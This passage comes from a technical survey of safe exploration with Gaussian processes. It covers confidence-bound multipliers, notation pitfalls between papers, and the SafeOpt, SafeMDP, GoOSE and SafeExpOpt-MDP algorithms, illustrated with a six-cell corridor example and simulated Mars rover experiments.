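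Researchers often use smaller multipliers in experiments than in their theorems. Srinivas and colleagues found by cross-validation that dividing b² by 5 improved their results. A smaller multiplier is reasonable when an interval that misses the true value loses only a little reward, but their result can't be used to choose a safe width for g.

### Measurements fixed in advance

Fiedler and colleagues also give a bound for measurement points that do not depend on the noise, such as a route planned before the first reading. For N readings, the half-width of the interval is

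Bσ(s) + R √(wᵀw) √(N + 2√(N ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

It holds at all states together, but for only one value of N. If the designer had planned the corridor's two measurements in advance, the lower bound at cell 2 would be −0.77 instead of −1.45. To use this tighter bound, a safe explorer could plan a batch of measurements inside its known safe area, take them all, and only then recompute its bounds. Each batch would need its own share of δ, and its bound could use only that batch's readings, because the earlier readings influenced the plan.

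### Results from 2025 and 2026

For measurements chosen along the way, the multiplier contains √γ. For measurements fixed in advance, it need only grow logarithmically with the number of readings if the kernel is regular enough. Researchers asked in 2021 whether a better proof could remove √γ from the first case too. In 2023 Tor Lattimore showed that it could not in a continuous-time version of the problem. Hu and Simchi-Levi settled the original version in November 2026, also in the negative, by constructing a kernel for which the smallest valid multiplier grows like

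B + (R/√λ) √(γ + ln(1/δ)),

up to constant factors.

The function in their example is linear in the first of two coordinates, and a periodic kernel allows additional variation in the second. The measurement plan reuses the same values of the second coordinate and sets the first from a weighted sum of the noise in earlier readings. This moves the estimated slope away from the true one. With probability at least 6/11, the error at a point chosen beforehand is then at least a constant times B + (R/√λ)√γ.

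The plan uses the true function to calculate the noise exactly, which no real agent could do. The result therefore rules out a better general-purpose formula, but it does not show that a rover exploring in the usual way needs such wide intervals. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the same problem can occur with a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel on its own.

*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (Metelli, Drago and Mussi, 2025) derives an inequality that gives narrower intervals when the noise depends on the function value, as it does for pass-or-fail labels with a logistic likelihood. A label with pass probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the function value is 0 but only 0.0066 when it is 5. Earlier inequalities either depended on the number of features, which is infinite for many kernels, or divided by the lowest slope of the logistic curve anywhere in the domain.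 That slope is also p(1 − p), so dividing by it can multiply a bound by 150 in this example. The new inequality avoids both problems by using each label's own variance. It assumes bounded noise, and pass-or-fail labels meet this condition.

Hu and Simchi-Levi also list tighter kernel bounds from 2024 by Flynn and Reeb and 2026 results by Maran and Szepesvári for functions that do not quite fit the kernel. The 2026 results matter in practice because the standard theorems assume that the kernel is exactly right.

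*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) derives a data-dependent bound for a GP that approximates the full kernel with a limited number of waves. To guard against the overconfidence of such approximations, the method bounds the error from leaving out the other waves and includes it in the interval.

### Notation traps

The papers use the same letters for different quantities, and copying a formula from one into another can change the width several times over.

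| Source | Half-width | Added to diagonal of K | Assumption on norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | √β σ | σ² | norm² ≤ B |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | βσ | λ | norm ≤ B |
| Wachi and Sui | √β σ | σ² | norm² ≤ B |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Uσ/√ρ | ρ | norm ≤ D |
| Hu and Simchi-Levi | ρσ | λ² | norm ≤ B |

Hu and Simchi-Levi also define γ without the factor ½, so their γ is twice the one used here.

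The most consequential mix-up is in the first lemma of Wachi and Sui, on which their safety guarantee depends. They set β to the Chowdhury–Gopalan expression, B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), but then multiply the posterior standard deviation by √β instead of β. They also add the noise variance to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, where the Chowdhury–Gopalan theorem they cite requires λ = 1 + 2/T. The theorem therefore does not cover their lemma.

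The difference changes the agent's decision in the corridor. A norm of 2 corresponds to B = 4 in their notation, so β is 4.41, the multiplier is 2.10 and the lower bound at cell 2 is −0.22, and the agent would enter. For the least favourable function of norm 2, this interval would miss about 24 percent of the time at that cell alone, although the lemma guarantees at most 5 percent over all cells and times. The lemma is false as stated, but the rest of their method can be kept if b is computed with the data-dependent formula.

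Replacing √β by β is not enough, because the value λ added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix must also change. For a run of 100 steps, the Chowdhury–Gopalan theorem uses λ = 1.02, about a hundred times the corridor's noise variance. The multiplier is then only 2.31, but the standard deviation at cell 2 is 0.765 and the lower bound is −1.33. Code that combined the multiplier of 2.31 with the usual standard deviation of 0.340 would give a lower bound of −0.29, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not cover Chowdhury and Gopalan's experiments, which set λ to the noise variance.

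In their experiments, Wachi and Sui replace the formulas with constants, β = 2 for safety and α = 3 for reward. Their definition of the safety interval takes the square root of β, which would make the safety multiplier 1.41 instead of 2. A multiplier of 2 corresponds to a 2.3 percent chance that a given value lies below its lower bound, and 1.41 to a 7.9 percent chance. For reward, the text takes the square root of α, but the algorithm listing omits the square root. No method in their experiments took an unsafe action, but this does not validate the lemma, because the experiments did not use its formula.

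### Intersecting successive intervals

Each new reading updates the interval at every state and can make it wider. Suppose the agent stays in cells 0 and 1 until it has taken 50 readings in each. The standard deviation at cell 2 falls only from 0.340 to 0.296, because readings in other cells can't fully determine the value there. Meanwhile, the multiplier for a function drawn from the prior rises from 3.87 to 5.39, so the half-width at cell 2 grows from 1.32 to 1.60. With the data-dependent multiplier, it grows only from 1.94 to 1.97.

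Wachi and Sui avoid this by intersecting the intervals. At each step the agent keeps only the values that lie in the new interval and in all earlier ones:

Cₜ(s) = Cₜ₋₁(s) ∩ [μ(s) − bσ(s), μ(s) + bσ(s)].

The lower end of the confidence interval is the highest lower bound so far, and the upper end is the lowest upper bound so far. For states known to be safe at the start, the interval initially runs from the threshold h upwards, so its lower end never falls below h.

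Whenever all the intervals contain the true value, so does their intersection, so a joint probability guarantee for the intervals also covers the intersection. Intersecting them also prevents the lower bounds from falling, so once a cell's lower bound is above the threshold, it stays there. Without the intersection, a cell could lose its safe status while the agent was in it.

This reasoning fails for intervals that are valid only one at a time. In the earlier example of repeated averaging, the intersection of the first 100 intervals would exclude the true value about 37 percent of the time. An agent that uses b = 2 should therefore not intersect its intervals.

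Sometimes no value lies in all the intervals. After the agent's first two readings, its data-dependent interval for g(1) runs from 0.24 to 1.36. Suppose the safety sensor then drifts, and after 50 readings in each cell the averages are 1.0 in cell 0 and 0.1 in cell 1. The new interval for g(1) runs from 0.01 to 0.19, entirely below the first, so the intersection is empty.

If the assumptions held, the chance of an empty intersection at any state at any time would be at most δ. An empty intersection is therefore evidence that an assumption is false. The noise may be larger than R or drifting, the norm may exceed B, the kernel may be wrong, or g may have changed over time. A program should check for an empty intersection after every update, because code that only stores the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound will keep running with a lower bound above the upper one. All the agent's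 intervals depend on the same assumptions, so an empty intersection in one cell casts doubt on the bounds in every other cell.

Overlapping intervals do not show that the model is correct. In cells far from the data, the intervals are wide and overlap almost regardless of the true values, so a wrong model can go unnoticed until the agent arrives. Intersecting the intervals also makes some errors permanent. If an early interval was too narrow and its lower bound too high, later data can't lower that bound, and the agent may go on treating an unsafe cell as safe. The agent should therefore restart the intersection whenever it changes the kernel or noise settings, so that it doesn't keep bounds from a model it no longer uses.

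## Pessimistic safety estimates: deciding which states may be visited

If the lower bound on g at a state is above the threshold, the agent can treat the state itself as safe. An agent that moves must also be able to reach the state without passing through unsafe ones, and to leave it again. The standard method for handling all three conditions developed from a simpler one for problems without movement.

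### SafeOpt: trying any option at once

In the problems Sui and colleagues studied, every option is available in every round. A doctor, for example, can switch from one stimulation pattern to any other without passing through the patterns in between. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, uses one function for both benefit and safety. It looks for the best option without trying any whose value is below the threshold.

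SafeOpt starts from a few options known to be safe and extends the set using a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change per unit of distance. If the lower bound at a safe option is 0.6 and L is 1, an option 0.5 away has a value of at least 0.1, so it is also safe if the threshold is 0.

In each round, SafeOpt considers two kinds of safe option. Some could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the safe set. Others, called expanders, are options whose value, if it turned out to be as high as their upper bound, would allow at least one new option to be classified as safe. SafeOpt tries the option with the widest interval among both kinds.

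The expanders matter because the algorithm may have to sample a mediocre option before it can reach the best one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the highest upper bound within the safe set. They drew 100 random functions from a GP and ran both algorithms on each function from 100 safe starting points, with 100 rounds per run. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it did not pick options at the edge of the safe set whose values were only just above the threshold.

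They also ran both algorithms on film ratings and on muscle responses recorded from rats with spinal cord injuries. Both algorithms very rarely chose anything below the threshold, while the unrestricted optimistic rule quickly did. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, the unrestricted rule's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold.

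### A one-way door

A rover cannot jump straight to the square it needs to measure. Suppose a door between cells 2 and 3 of the corridor opens only to the right, and the agent has established that cell 3 is safe but knows little about cell 4. SafeOpt's test would let it through the door because cell 3 is safe. If the agent can stand still in cell 3, it survives but cannot collect reward or data elsewhere. If it has to keep moving, as an aircraft does, its only move is into cell 4, which may be unsafe.

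The agent should therefore enter cell 3 only if it knows a safe way back, which need not be the way it came. If a side passage led from cell 4 to cell 0, the agent could enter cell 3 once it had also established that cell 4 was safe, even without having visited it. A rover that can drive down a slope but not up it faces the same problem at craters and steep descents.

### The SafeMDP procedure

Turchetta and colleagues added these requirements to SafeOpt in their 2016 algorithm, SafeMDP. It needs an initial safe set in which the agent can travel safely between any two states. With low(s) and up(s) for the lower and upper bounds on g(s), and d for the distance between two states, each round has six steps:

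1. Compute low(s) and up(s) from the GP, intersecting each interval with the earlier ones.
2. List every state s for which some state s' in the current safe set satisfies low(s') − L d(s, s') ≥ h.
3. Keep only the listed states that the agent can reach in one move from the current safe set, and from which it can return to that set through listed states. These form the new pessimistic safe set.
4. Find the expanders, the states s in the new set for which up(s) − L d(s, s') ≥ h for at least one state s' not on the list.
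5. Choose the expander with the widest interval and travel to it by the shortest safe path.
6. Measure g there, update the GP and start again. Stop when there are no expanders left or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

To check the return condition in step 3, the program starts with the current safe set and adds any listed state that has an action leading into the set. It repeats this with the enlarged set until nothing more can be added, which takes at most as many rounds as there are states. This takes much less computation than the method of Moldovan and Abbeel, which also requires that the agent be able to return but solves a large linear program at every step. SafeMDP avoids the linear program by treating the uncertainty about safety separately from the known map of moves.

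SafeMDP has no reward to maximise, so it drops SafeOpt's search for the best option. Choosing the most uncertain expander gains the most information per reading, but it can send the agent back and forth across the safe region, so the agent usually makes far more moves than it takes readings.

The steps above assume that safety depends only on the state. When safety also depends on the action, as it does for a rover on a slope, Turchetta and colleagues insert an artificial state for each move. The agent passes through this state on the way to the next square, and the state's safety value is the safety of the move. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

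### The corridor, one cell at a time

The simplest test for a new cell compares the cell's own lower bound with the safety threshold and needs no Lipschitz constant. With b = 2, the lower bound is −0.19 at cell 2, as before, and 0.222 − 2 × 0.678 = −1.13 at cell 3. The threshold is −0.5, so the agent refuses cell 3 and admits cell 2, which is one move away and has a way back.

The agent moves to cell 2 and takes a reading. What it may do next depends on the result:

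- After a reading of 0.5, the lower bound at cell 3 is −0.41, so the agent admits the cell.
- After a reading of 0.3, the lower bound is −0.75, so it does not.

The dividing line is a reading of about 0.45. Before the agent moves, the model gives a 55 percent chance of a reading at least that high. After a reading of 0.3, more readings may not help. If the true values in the first three cells were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, the lower bound at cell 3 would be −0.60 even if the agent knew all three exactly. Exploration would end at cell 2, even if cell 3 is safe.

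With b = 3, the lower bound at cell 2 is −0.53, so the agent has to stay in cells 0 and 1. If it takes a second reading in each of them and the averages stay at 1.0 and 0.8, the standard deviation at cell 2 falls to 0.319 and the lower bound rises to −0.47, so the agent can enter cell 2. A wider interval can delay exploration, as it does here, or stop it altogether.

### Direct bounds and Lipschitz bounds

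Step 2 of SafeMDP takes the lower bound at a state already in the safe set and subtracts the largest fall that L allows, instead of using the lower bound at the new state. The two rules give different results in the corridor, where neighbouring cells are 1 apart. All the bounds in the table use b = 2, and the agent admits a cell if its bound is at least −0.5.

| Rule | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 3 after 0.5 in cell 2 | Cell 3 after 0.3 in cell 2 |
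|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.19 | −1.13 | −0.41 | −0.75 |
| Lipschitz, L = 1 | −0.39 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.88 |
| Lipschitz, L = 0.5 | 0.11 | −0.39 | −0.19 | −0.38 |

With L = 1, the agent may enter cell 2 but not cell 3, even after the good reading. The lower bound at cell 1 is 0.61. Subtracting 1 for cell 2 gives a value that still meets the safety threshold, but subtracting 2 for cell 3 does not.

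With L = 0.5, cell 3 passes the test before the agent has taken any reading in cell 2, and still passes after the bad reading. Before that reading, the GP gives a 14 percent chance that cell 3 is unsafe, but the Lipschitz rule does not use this probability because it treats L as certain. Under the corridor's prior, neighbouring cells differ by more than 0.5 about 30 percent of the time and by more than 1 about 4 percent of the time, so L = 0.5 is not a cautious choice.

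A smaller L makes the problem worse. A designer might estimate L as 0.2, the difference between the two readings. The bound at cell 5 would then be 0.61 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.19, and the whole corridor would count as safe after only two readings at one end, purely because of the smaller assumed L.

In practice most people use the direct rule. Sui and colleagues show that SafeOpt can accept an option that passes either test, and they prove a version of their theorem for this variant with a looser limit on the number of rounds. They add that SafeOpt can also rely on the GP bounds alone. The SafeMDP experiments and later ones by the same group do this because L is hard to estimate for an unknown function. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* similarly objects that the regularity assumption adds a critical setting for the designer to choose. Its method uses the GP posterior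 directly to find the most informative safe measurement.

The direct rule can be more restrictive than the Lipschitz rule. If the norm of g is at most 2, the rigorous multiplier is 5.71 and the direct bound at cell 2 is −1.45. This limit on the norm also means that g can fall by at most 0.97 between neighbouring cells. The lower bound at cell 1 is 0.24 with the same multiplier, so the Lipschitz bound at cell 2 is −0.73. That is still too low for the agent to enter the cell, but it is much closer. The agent can use the higher of the two bounds here without a new assumption, because both follow from the limit on the norm.

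Without intersected intervals, the direct rule also lets the safe set shrink. If the agent enters cell 2 and measures −0.4, the lower bound there becomes −0.52, but the agent can still step back to cell 1. On a longer trip, a cell on the only route back could lose its safe status while the agent is beyond it. The program needs a rule for this case, such as returning by the path with the highest lower bounds.

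### The safety and completeness theorem

Turchetta and colleagues prove two things about SafeMDP. The agent never visits an unsafe state, and after finitely many readings it has found every state that it could have established as safe. Both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, under these conditions:

- The function g never changes faster than L, and its RKHS norm is within the assumed limit.
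- The noise has mean zero given everything observed so far, and its size never exceeds a known limit σₙ.
- The initial set contains at least one state, all its states are safe, and the agent can travel between any two of them without leaving the set.
- The agent uses the multiplier from the older theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, which comes to about 308 for the corridor.

The safety part follows by induction. The initial states are safe by assumption. If every interval contains the true value, then g(s') ≥ low(s') for every state s' in the safe set, and g(s) ≥ low(s') − L d(s, s') for any state s. Every state that passes the test in step 2 therefore has g(s) ≥ h.

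To define completeness, imagine an agent that can learn g to within ε at any state in its safe set. It adds each state s that is one move away, has a safe way back and satisfies g(s') − ε − L d(s, s') ≥ h for some s' in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. SafeMDP's final set contains every state this agent would find, and no state that the same process with ε = 0 would miss. SafeMDP gets there within t readings, where t is the first number for which

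t / (b²γ) ≥ C N / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σₙ²).

Here γ is the maximum information gain from t readings, b is the multiplier at that time, and N is the number of states found with ε = 0.

The proof shows that exploration ends, but the formula greatly overstates how long it takes. For the corridor, with δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1, a norm of at most 2 and all six cells reachable, it gives about 10¹⁴ readings, or about 7.5 million with the tighter multiplier for a fixed function. Wachi and Sui prove a version that counts moves instead of readings. It multiplies the right-hand side by the diameter of the map, which is the largest number of moves the agent might need to get from one state to another. On an open grid of 120 by 70 squares, the diameter is 188 moves.

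Exploration can also be complete in the theorem's sense even though the agent never explores a safe plateau surrounded by steep slopes. The designer cannot fix this by adding a square on the plateau to the initial set, because the agent must be able to travel safely between any two initial states.

The agent can also fail to cross a region where every state is safe. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, it can infer that the next corridor cell is safe only if the current cell's value is at least −0.5 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.6. If g were 0.3 in every cell, the whole corridor would be well above the safety threshold of −0.5, but the agent would never leave its initial set. A finer grid would solve this, because g can change less between neighbouring cells. With half the spacing, the lower bound for the next cell would be 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is above the threshold, so the agent could classify each cell as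 safe in turn.

### SafeMDP on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on an elevation model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with one state per square metre. The simulated rover could move in four directions and climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. To leave a safety margin, they treated any climb steeper than 25 degrees as unsafe. The rover started on fairly level ground. One corner of the area had a hill it could not climb, and another had a crater it could not leave.

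The rover experiment compared SafeMDP with four other strategies, three of which leave out one part of the algorithm. Each strategy ran for 525 iterations or until the rover first attempted an unsafe move.

| Strategy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of that area |
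| No return condition | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety condition | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The safety test and the return condition are both necessary, since the rover failed or got stuck when either was removed. Removing the expanders only slowed exploration, because the rover then measured whichever safe move was most uncertain, even if the result could not give it access to new areas. SafeMDP left some safe moves near the crater unexplored because the model had too little data to classify them.

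The experiment is stronger evidence for the design than for the theorem, because it did not use the theorem's multiplier or its Lipschitz test. Turchetta and colleagues set β to a constant 2, which gives b = 1.41 under their formula for the interval, and they aimed for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. The comparison covers a single area and starting region, with tuned kernel settings, so it can't show how often the rover would fail elsewhere with the same settings.

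### The optimistic safe set

Outside the pessimistic safe set, some states are almost certainly unsafe, while the safety of others is still unknown. To tell them apart, the agent computes an optimistic safe set, using upper bounds on safety instead of lower bounds. This set contains every state that could still turn out to be safe, that the agent could reach through other such states, and from which it could return. Being in this set is not enough for a state to be one the agent is allowed to enter.

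The agent can use the optimistic set to rule states out. After the first two corridor readings, the upper bounds with b = 2 are all well above the threshold of −0.5, so the optimistic set contains all six cells. Suppose the agent then reads −0.35 in cell 2. The lower bound there is −0.47, so cell 2 is still safe, but the upper bound at cell 3 falls to −0.55 and cell 3 leaves the set. The upper bound at cell 4 is −0.12, above the threshold, but the agent can reach cells 4 and 5 only through cell 3. They therefore leave the set too, and the agent can stop planning for them.

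Comparing the optimistic set with the pessimistic one also shows where exploration could still be useful. A state in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one is worth investigating if it might offer a high reward or lead to a state that does. When the two sets are the same, the agent has nothing more to learn about where it can go. It can often stop exploring earlier, once no undecided state could improve its plan for collecting reward.

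Some papers define the optimistic set with a Lipschitz constant, admitting a state s if up(s') − L d(s, s') ≥ h for some s' already in the set. This formula excludes states that the agent will never be able to establish as safe. The papers describe the excluded states as unsafe with high probability, but many of these states may be safe. Suppose L = 1 and the agent knows that g(1) is 0.8 and g(2) is 0.4. The formula gives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for cell 3 and so excludes it, although g(3) could be anything from −0.6 to 1.4. Direct upper bounds exclude a state only if it is probably unsafe or cut off by states that are.

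### Exploring towards a goal

SafeMDP is designed to map everything it can safely reach, which wastes readings if the agent only needs to reach one place. If the corridor also extended 100 cells to the left, SafeMDP would take readings at both ends of its safe region, even with cell 5 as the goal. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with the GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration) algorithm.

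GoOSE works as an addition to any existing algorithm that chooses targets without regard to safety:

1. The existing algorithm picks a target from the optimistic safe set.
2. If the target is in the pessimistic safe set, the agent goes there.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the undecided states by how useful they are for reaching the target. It usually gives the highest rank to states with the cheapest remaining path through the optimistic set.
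4. It finds the highest-ranked state that a good reading somewhere in the safe set could establish as safe. Among the safe states that could provide such a reading, the agent measures the most uncertain.
5. It updates both sets and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the target is either safe to visit or ruled out. If it is ruled out, the existing algorithm picks a new one.

In the corridor, with cell 5 as the target and L = 1, cells 4 and 5 rank highest, but no reading in cells 0 to 2 could show that either is safe. Cell 3 is the best available candidate, so the agent measures cell 2.

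GoOSE also updates its safe set faster. SafeMDP adds only states that are one move from the previous set, so if the agent has enough evidence to add a chain of ten new states, it needs ten rounds to do so. GoOSE repeats the expansion within a single round until the set stops changing. Its safety and completeness theorem has the same form as SafeMDP's and holds for any ranking, so a poor ranking makes the agent take more measurements but does not make it less safe. If every state has the same rank, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does.

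The tests used b = 3 and the direct rule. On 800 random grid worlds with sides of 20 to 90 squares, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer readings than SafeMDP to find a safe path to a given goal. Turchetta and colleagues then simulated 64 journeys on maps of 16 places on Mars, with squares 10 metres wide. They also tested the 2018 method of Wachi and colleagues, which plans for reward and safety together but does not guarantee that it will find a path if one exists. The results are averages relative to SafeMDP, which counts as 100 percent:

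| Measure | GoOSE | 2018 method |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeMDP can't use a goal, so the first column mostly shows how much an agent gains from having one. The comparison with the 2018 method is more informative. GoOSE needed fewer readings and much less computing time, but its route cost was about 18 times as high because it chooses informative places to measure regardless of distance. Which method is better for a rover depends on whether driving or measuring uses more resources. Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking distant states lower, which would shorten the route without affecting the safety guarantee.

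The rover in these tests also started with more information than the corridor agent. Before each set of journeys, the researchers fitted the kernel to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on the map, which they say could come from satellite images. These measurements include both steep and level ground, which avoids the bias of fitting the kernel only to places already known to be safe. The printed constraint is missing a minus sign in front of the absolute slope, which any implementation of the test needs to add. As printed, it requires the absolute slope to be at least a negative number, which is true of every step.

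## Optimistic reward estimates: planning inside the safe region

Within the pessimistic safe set, the agent still has to find out which states are worth visiting. It judges them by the upper bound on reward, μ + bσ. In the corridor, the multipliers are 2 for safety and 3 for reward, as in the experiments of Wachi and Sui, and the safe set contains cells 0, 1 and 2. After the first two readings, the reward bounds are:

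| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.32 | 2.27 | 2.82 | 3.00 |
| Lower bound | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.71 | −1.80 | −2.55 | −2.88 |
| In the safe set | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

### Why optimism works

Suppose for now that the agent can pick any safe cell at every step without having to travel. It picks the cell x with the highest upper bound, while the best cell is x*. If the intervals contain the true values, then

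r(x*) ≤ μ(x*) + bσ(x*) ≤ μ(x) + bσ(x) ≤ r(x) + 2bσ(x).

The middle step holds because x has the highest upper bound. Srinivas and colleagues show that the agent therefore loses at most 2bσ(x) by choosing x. A choice can be very poor only where the standard deviation is large, and a measurement there is very informative.

In the corridor, the agent picks cell 2 over cell 1 because its upper bound is higher, at 1.32 compared with 0.59. The agent can lose at most 2.04 in that step. A reading in cell 2 gives it 1.27 nats of information about the reward function, compared with 0.34 for another reading in cell 1. If the agent reads 0.3, the upper bound at cell 2 falls to about 0.59, barely above cell 1's. If it reads −0.2, the bound falls to 0.13 and the agent goes back to cell 1.

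### The regret bound

Regret is the total reward the agent loses by not choosing the best option at every step. Srinivas and colleagues bound it for their rule, GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), assuming the prior variance is at most 1. Γ denotes the maximum information gain from T readings, with a capital letter to distinguish it from the discount factor γ.

1. The loss at each step is at most 2bσ(x), so its square is at most 4b²σ²(x).
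2. The reading at x gains ½ ln(1 + σ²(x)/σₙ²) nats, and σ²(x) is at most ln(1 + σ²(x)/σₙ²) / ln(1 + 1/σₙ²).
3. The gains add up to at most Γ, so the squared losses add up to at most C b²Γ, with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σₙ²).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the regret is at most b√(C T Γ).

For the six corridor cells, an upper limit on Γ is easy to calculate by treating the cells as unrelated. With the multiplier for a function drawn from the prior and δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

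| Steps | b | Limit on Γ | Average loss per step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.38 | 22.3 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.89 | 36.1 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.11 | 49.9 | 0.08 |

The first row is useless because the best and worst cells rarely differ by as much as 3.3 under this prior. The bound implies that the average loss goes to zero, but it gives little information about a run of realistic length.

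For a fixed function of bounded norm, Chowdhury and Gopalan prove a regret bound that grows like Γ√T, because b contains √Γ. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 in two dimensions, the original bound on Γ makes the regret bound grow slightly faster than T, so it guarantees nothing. The later, tighter bound on Γ reduces the growth to about T^0.79. Chowdhury and Gopalan also analyse Thompson sampling, which replaces the upper confidence bound with a random draw from the posterior.

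The third step of the proof often gives a loose bound. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, points out that Γ measures the information from readings placed to be as informative as possible, whereas GP-UCB soon concentrates its readings around the best point. If all T readings were at one point, they would provide only ½ ln(1 + T/σₙ²) nats. For functions drawn from the prior, accounting for this concentration gives a regret bound of about √T, up to logarithmic factors, for the squared-exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > 2 and 2ν + d ≤ ν². In two dimensions the second condition requires ν of at least 2.73, which excludes ν = 5/2, so the older bound of T^0.64 still applies there. The constants in the new bound depend on the function drawn, and no formula for them is known.

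The problem is much easier without measurement noise. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) proves that, in this noise-free case, total regret with the squared-exponential kernel stays below a constant however long the run lasts.

### Putting the bound into a plan

An agent that has to travel needs a plan that takes account of the states on the way. The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states it leads to. Wachi and Sui use the upper bound U(s) = μ(s) + bσ(s) as the reward and allow only moves within the safe set:

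J(s) = max [U(s') + γJ(s')],

where the maximum is over the safe states s' that the agent can reach from s in one move. Value iteration solves this by starting from any guess for J and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the best plan from cell 1 is to move to cell 2 and stay there, for a total of 13.2, compared with 5.9 for staying in cell 1. The equation holds the agent's beliefs fixed, so the total counts the upper bound of 1.32 at every future step, even though a single reading would remove most of the excess. The agent compensates by replanning after each reading. If it reads 0.3 in cell 2 twice, the upper bound there falls to 0.51, below the 0.56 at cell 1, and the new plan is to return to cell 1.

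The argument for a single choice extends to plans. If the safe set contains every state on the best path, J is at least as high as the best achievable value. The true value of the agent's plan then falls short of the best by at most

2bσ(s₁) + γ · 2bσ(s₂) + γ² · 2bσ(s₃) + …,

where s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the states along the planned path. Uncertainty about states that the plan avoids does not enter the bound.

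### SafeExpOpt-MDP: mixing two plans

The equation tells the agent how to explore rewards inside a given safe set, but not when to spend time enlarging the set. SafeExpOpt-MDP, the 2018 algorithm of Wachi and colleagues, decides this at every step by comparing what the agent could earn if the undecided states were safe with what it could earn if they were not:

1. Measure reward and safety in the current state, and update both GPs.
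2. Sort all states into safe, unsafe and uncertain.
3. Solve an optimistic planning problem in which the uncertain states count as safe. Call its values J_opt.
4. Solve a pessimistic one in which they count as unsafe. Call its values J_pess.
5. Move to the safe state with the highest value of J_pess + η(J_opt − J_pess), where η is between 0 and 1.

The rewards in both problems are the posterior means plus a bonus for unexplored states. The difference J_opt − J_pess measures how much the agent could gain from learning about safety. An uncertain region that offers little reward adds little to this difference, so the agent ignores it. Moldovan and Abbeel's method instead gives every unvisited state the same bonus.

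To see how η works, suppose the agent is in cell 1 and knows that the reward is 0.5 in cell 0 and 0.1 in cells 1 and 2. Cell 3 is uncertain but has a reward of 1, and cells 4 and 5 are out of reach. Leaving out the exploration bonus, the two moves have these values:

| First move | Cell 3 counts as unsafe | Cell 3 counts as safe | Mixture, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to cell 0 | 5.00 | 7.96 | 6.48 |
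| Right, to cell 2 | 4.24 | 9.10 | 6.67 |

With η = 0.5, the agent moves right, towards where it can learn about cell 3. With any η below 0.4, it moves left and collects the reward it knows about.

The same example shows how the method can fail. In cell 2, the mixture leads the agent to stay and take more readings. If those readings can never establish whether cell 3 is safe, the agent stays indefinitely, collecting 0.1 per step when it could collect 0.5 two cells away. This happens in the corridor when the true safety values in the first three cells are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3.

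Wachi and colleagues prove that, on all but a limited number of steps, the mixture the algorithm calculates is close to the same mixture of the two optimal values. This result does not rule out the failure, because the mixture is not the value of any policy the agent could follow. Wachi and Sui's slides on the later algorithm accordingly list the 2018 method as guaranteeing safety but not optimality.

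### How the mixture performed

The first test used 100 randomly generated grids of 30 by 30 squares, with 100 iterations on each and η = 0.5. Rewards are relative to an agent that knows both the reward and safety functions.

| Method | Reward | Explored |
|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 ± 0.183 | 7.4% |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 ± 0.213 | 8.6% |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 ± 0.248 | 10.6% |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 ± 0.089 | – |

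If the margins are standard deviations across runs, the lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The lead over SafeMDP is about 2.4 standard errors, but SafeMDP is not designed to collect reward, so it is a weak baseline here.

Wachi and colleagues also simulated two rover missions on Martian terrain. The reward was 1 in every square inside a region of scientific interest and 0 elsewhere.

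| Method | First site | Holden Crater |
|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known | 63 | 458 |

At Holden Crater, knowing the safe squares in advance would have added only 11 to the reward, but also knowing where the region of interest was would have added another 380. The rover started in a large safe area with no reward, where it moved at random because all moves looked equally good. A GP fitted only to zero rewards cannot indicate the direction of the reward. Orbital images could, which is a good reason to use them in the prior mean for r.

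### SNO-MDP: safety first, reward second

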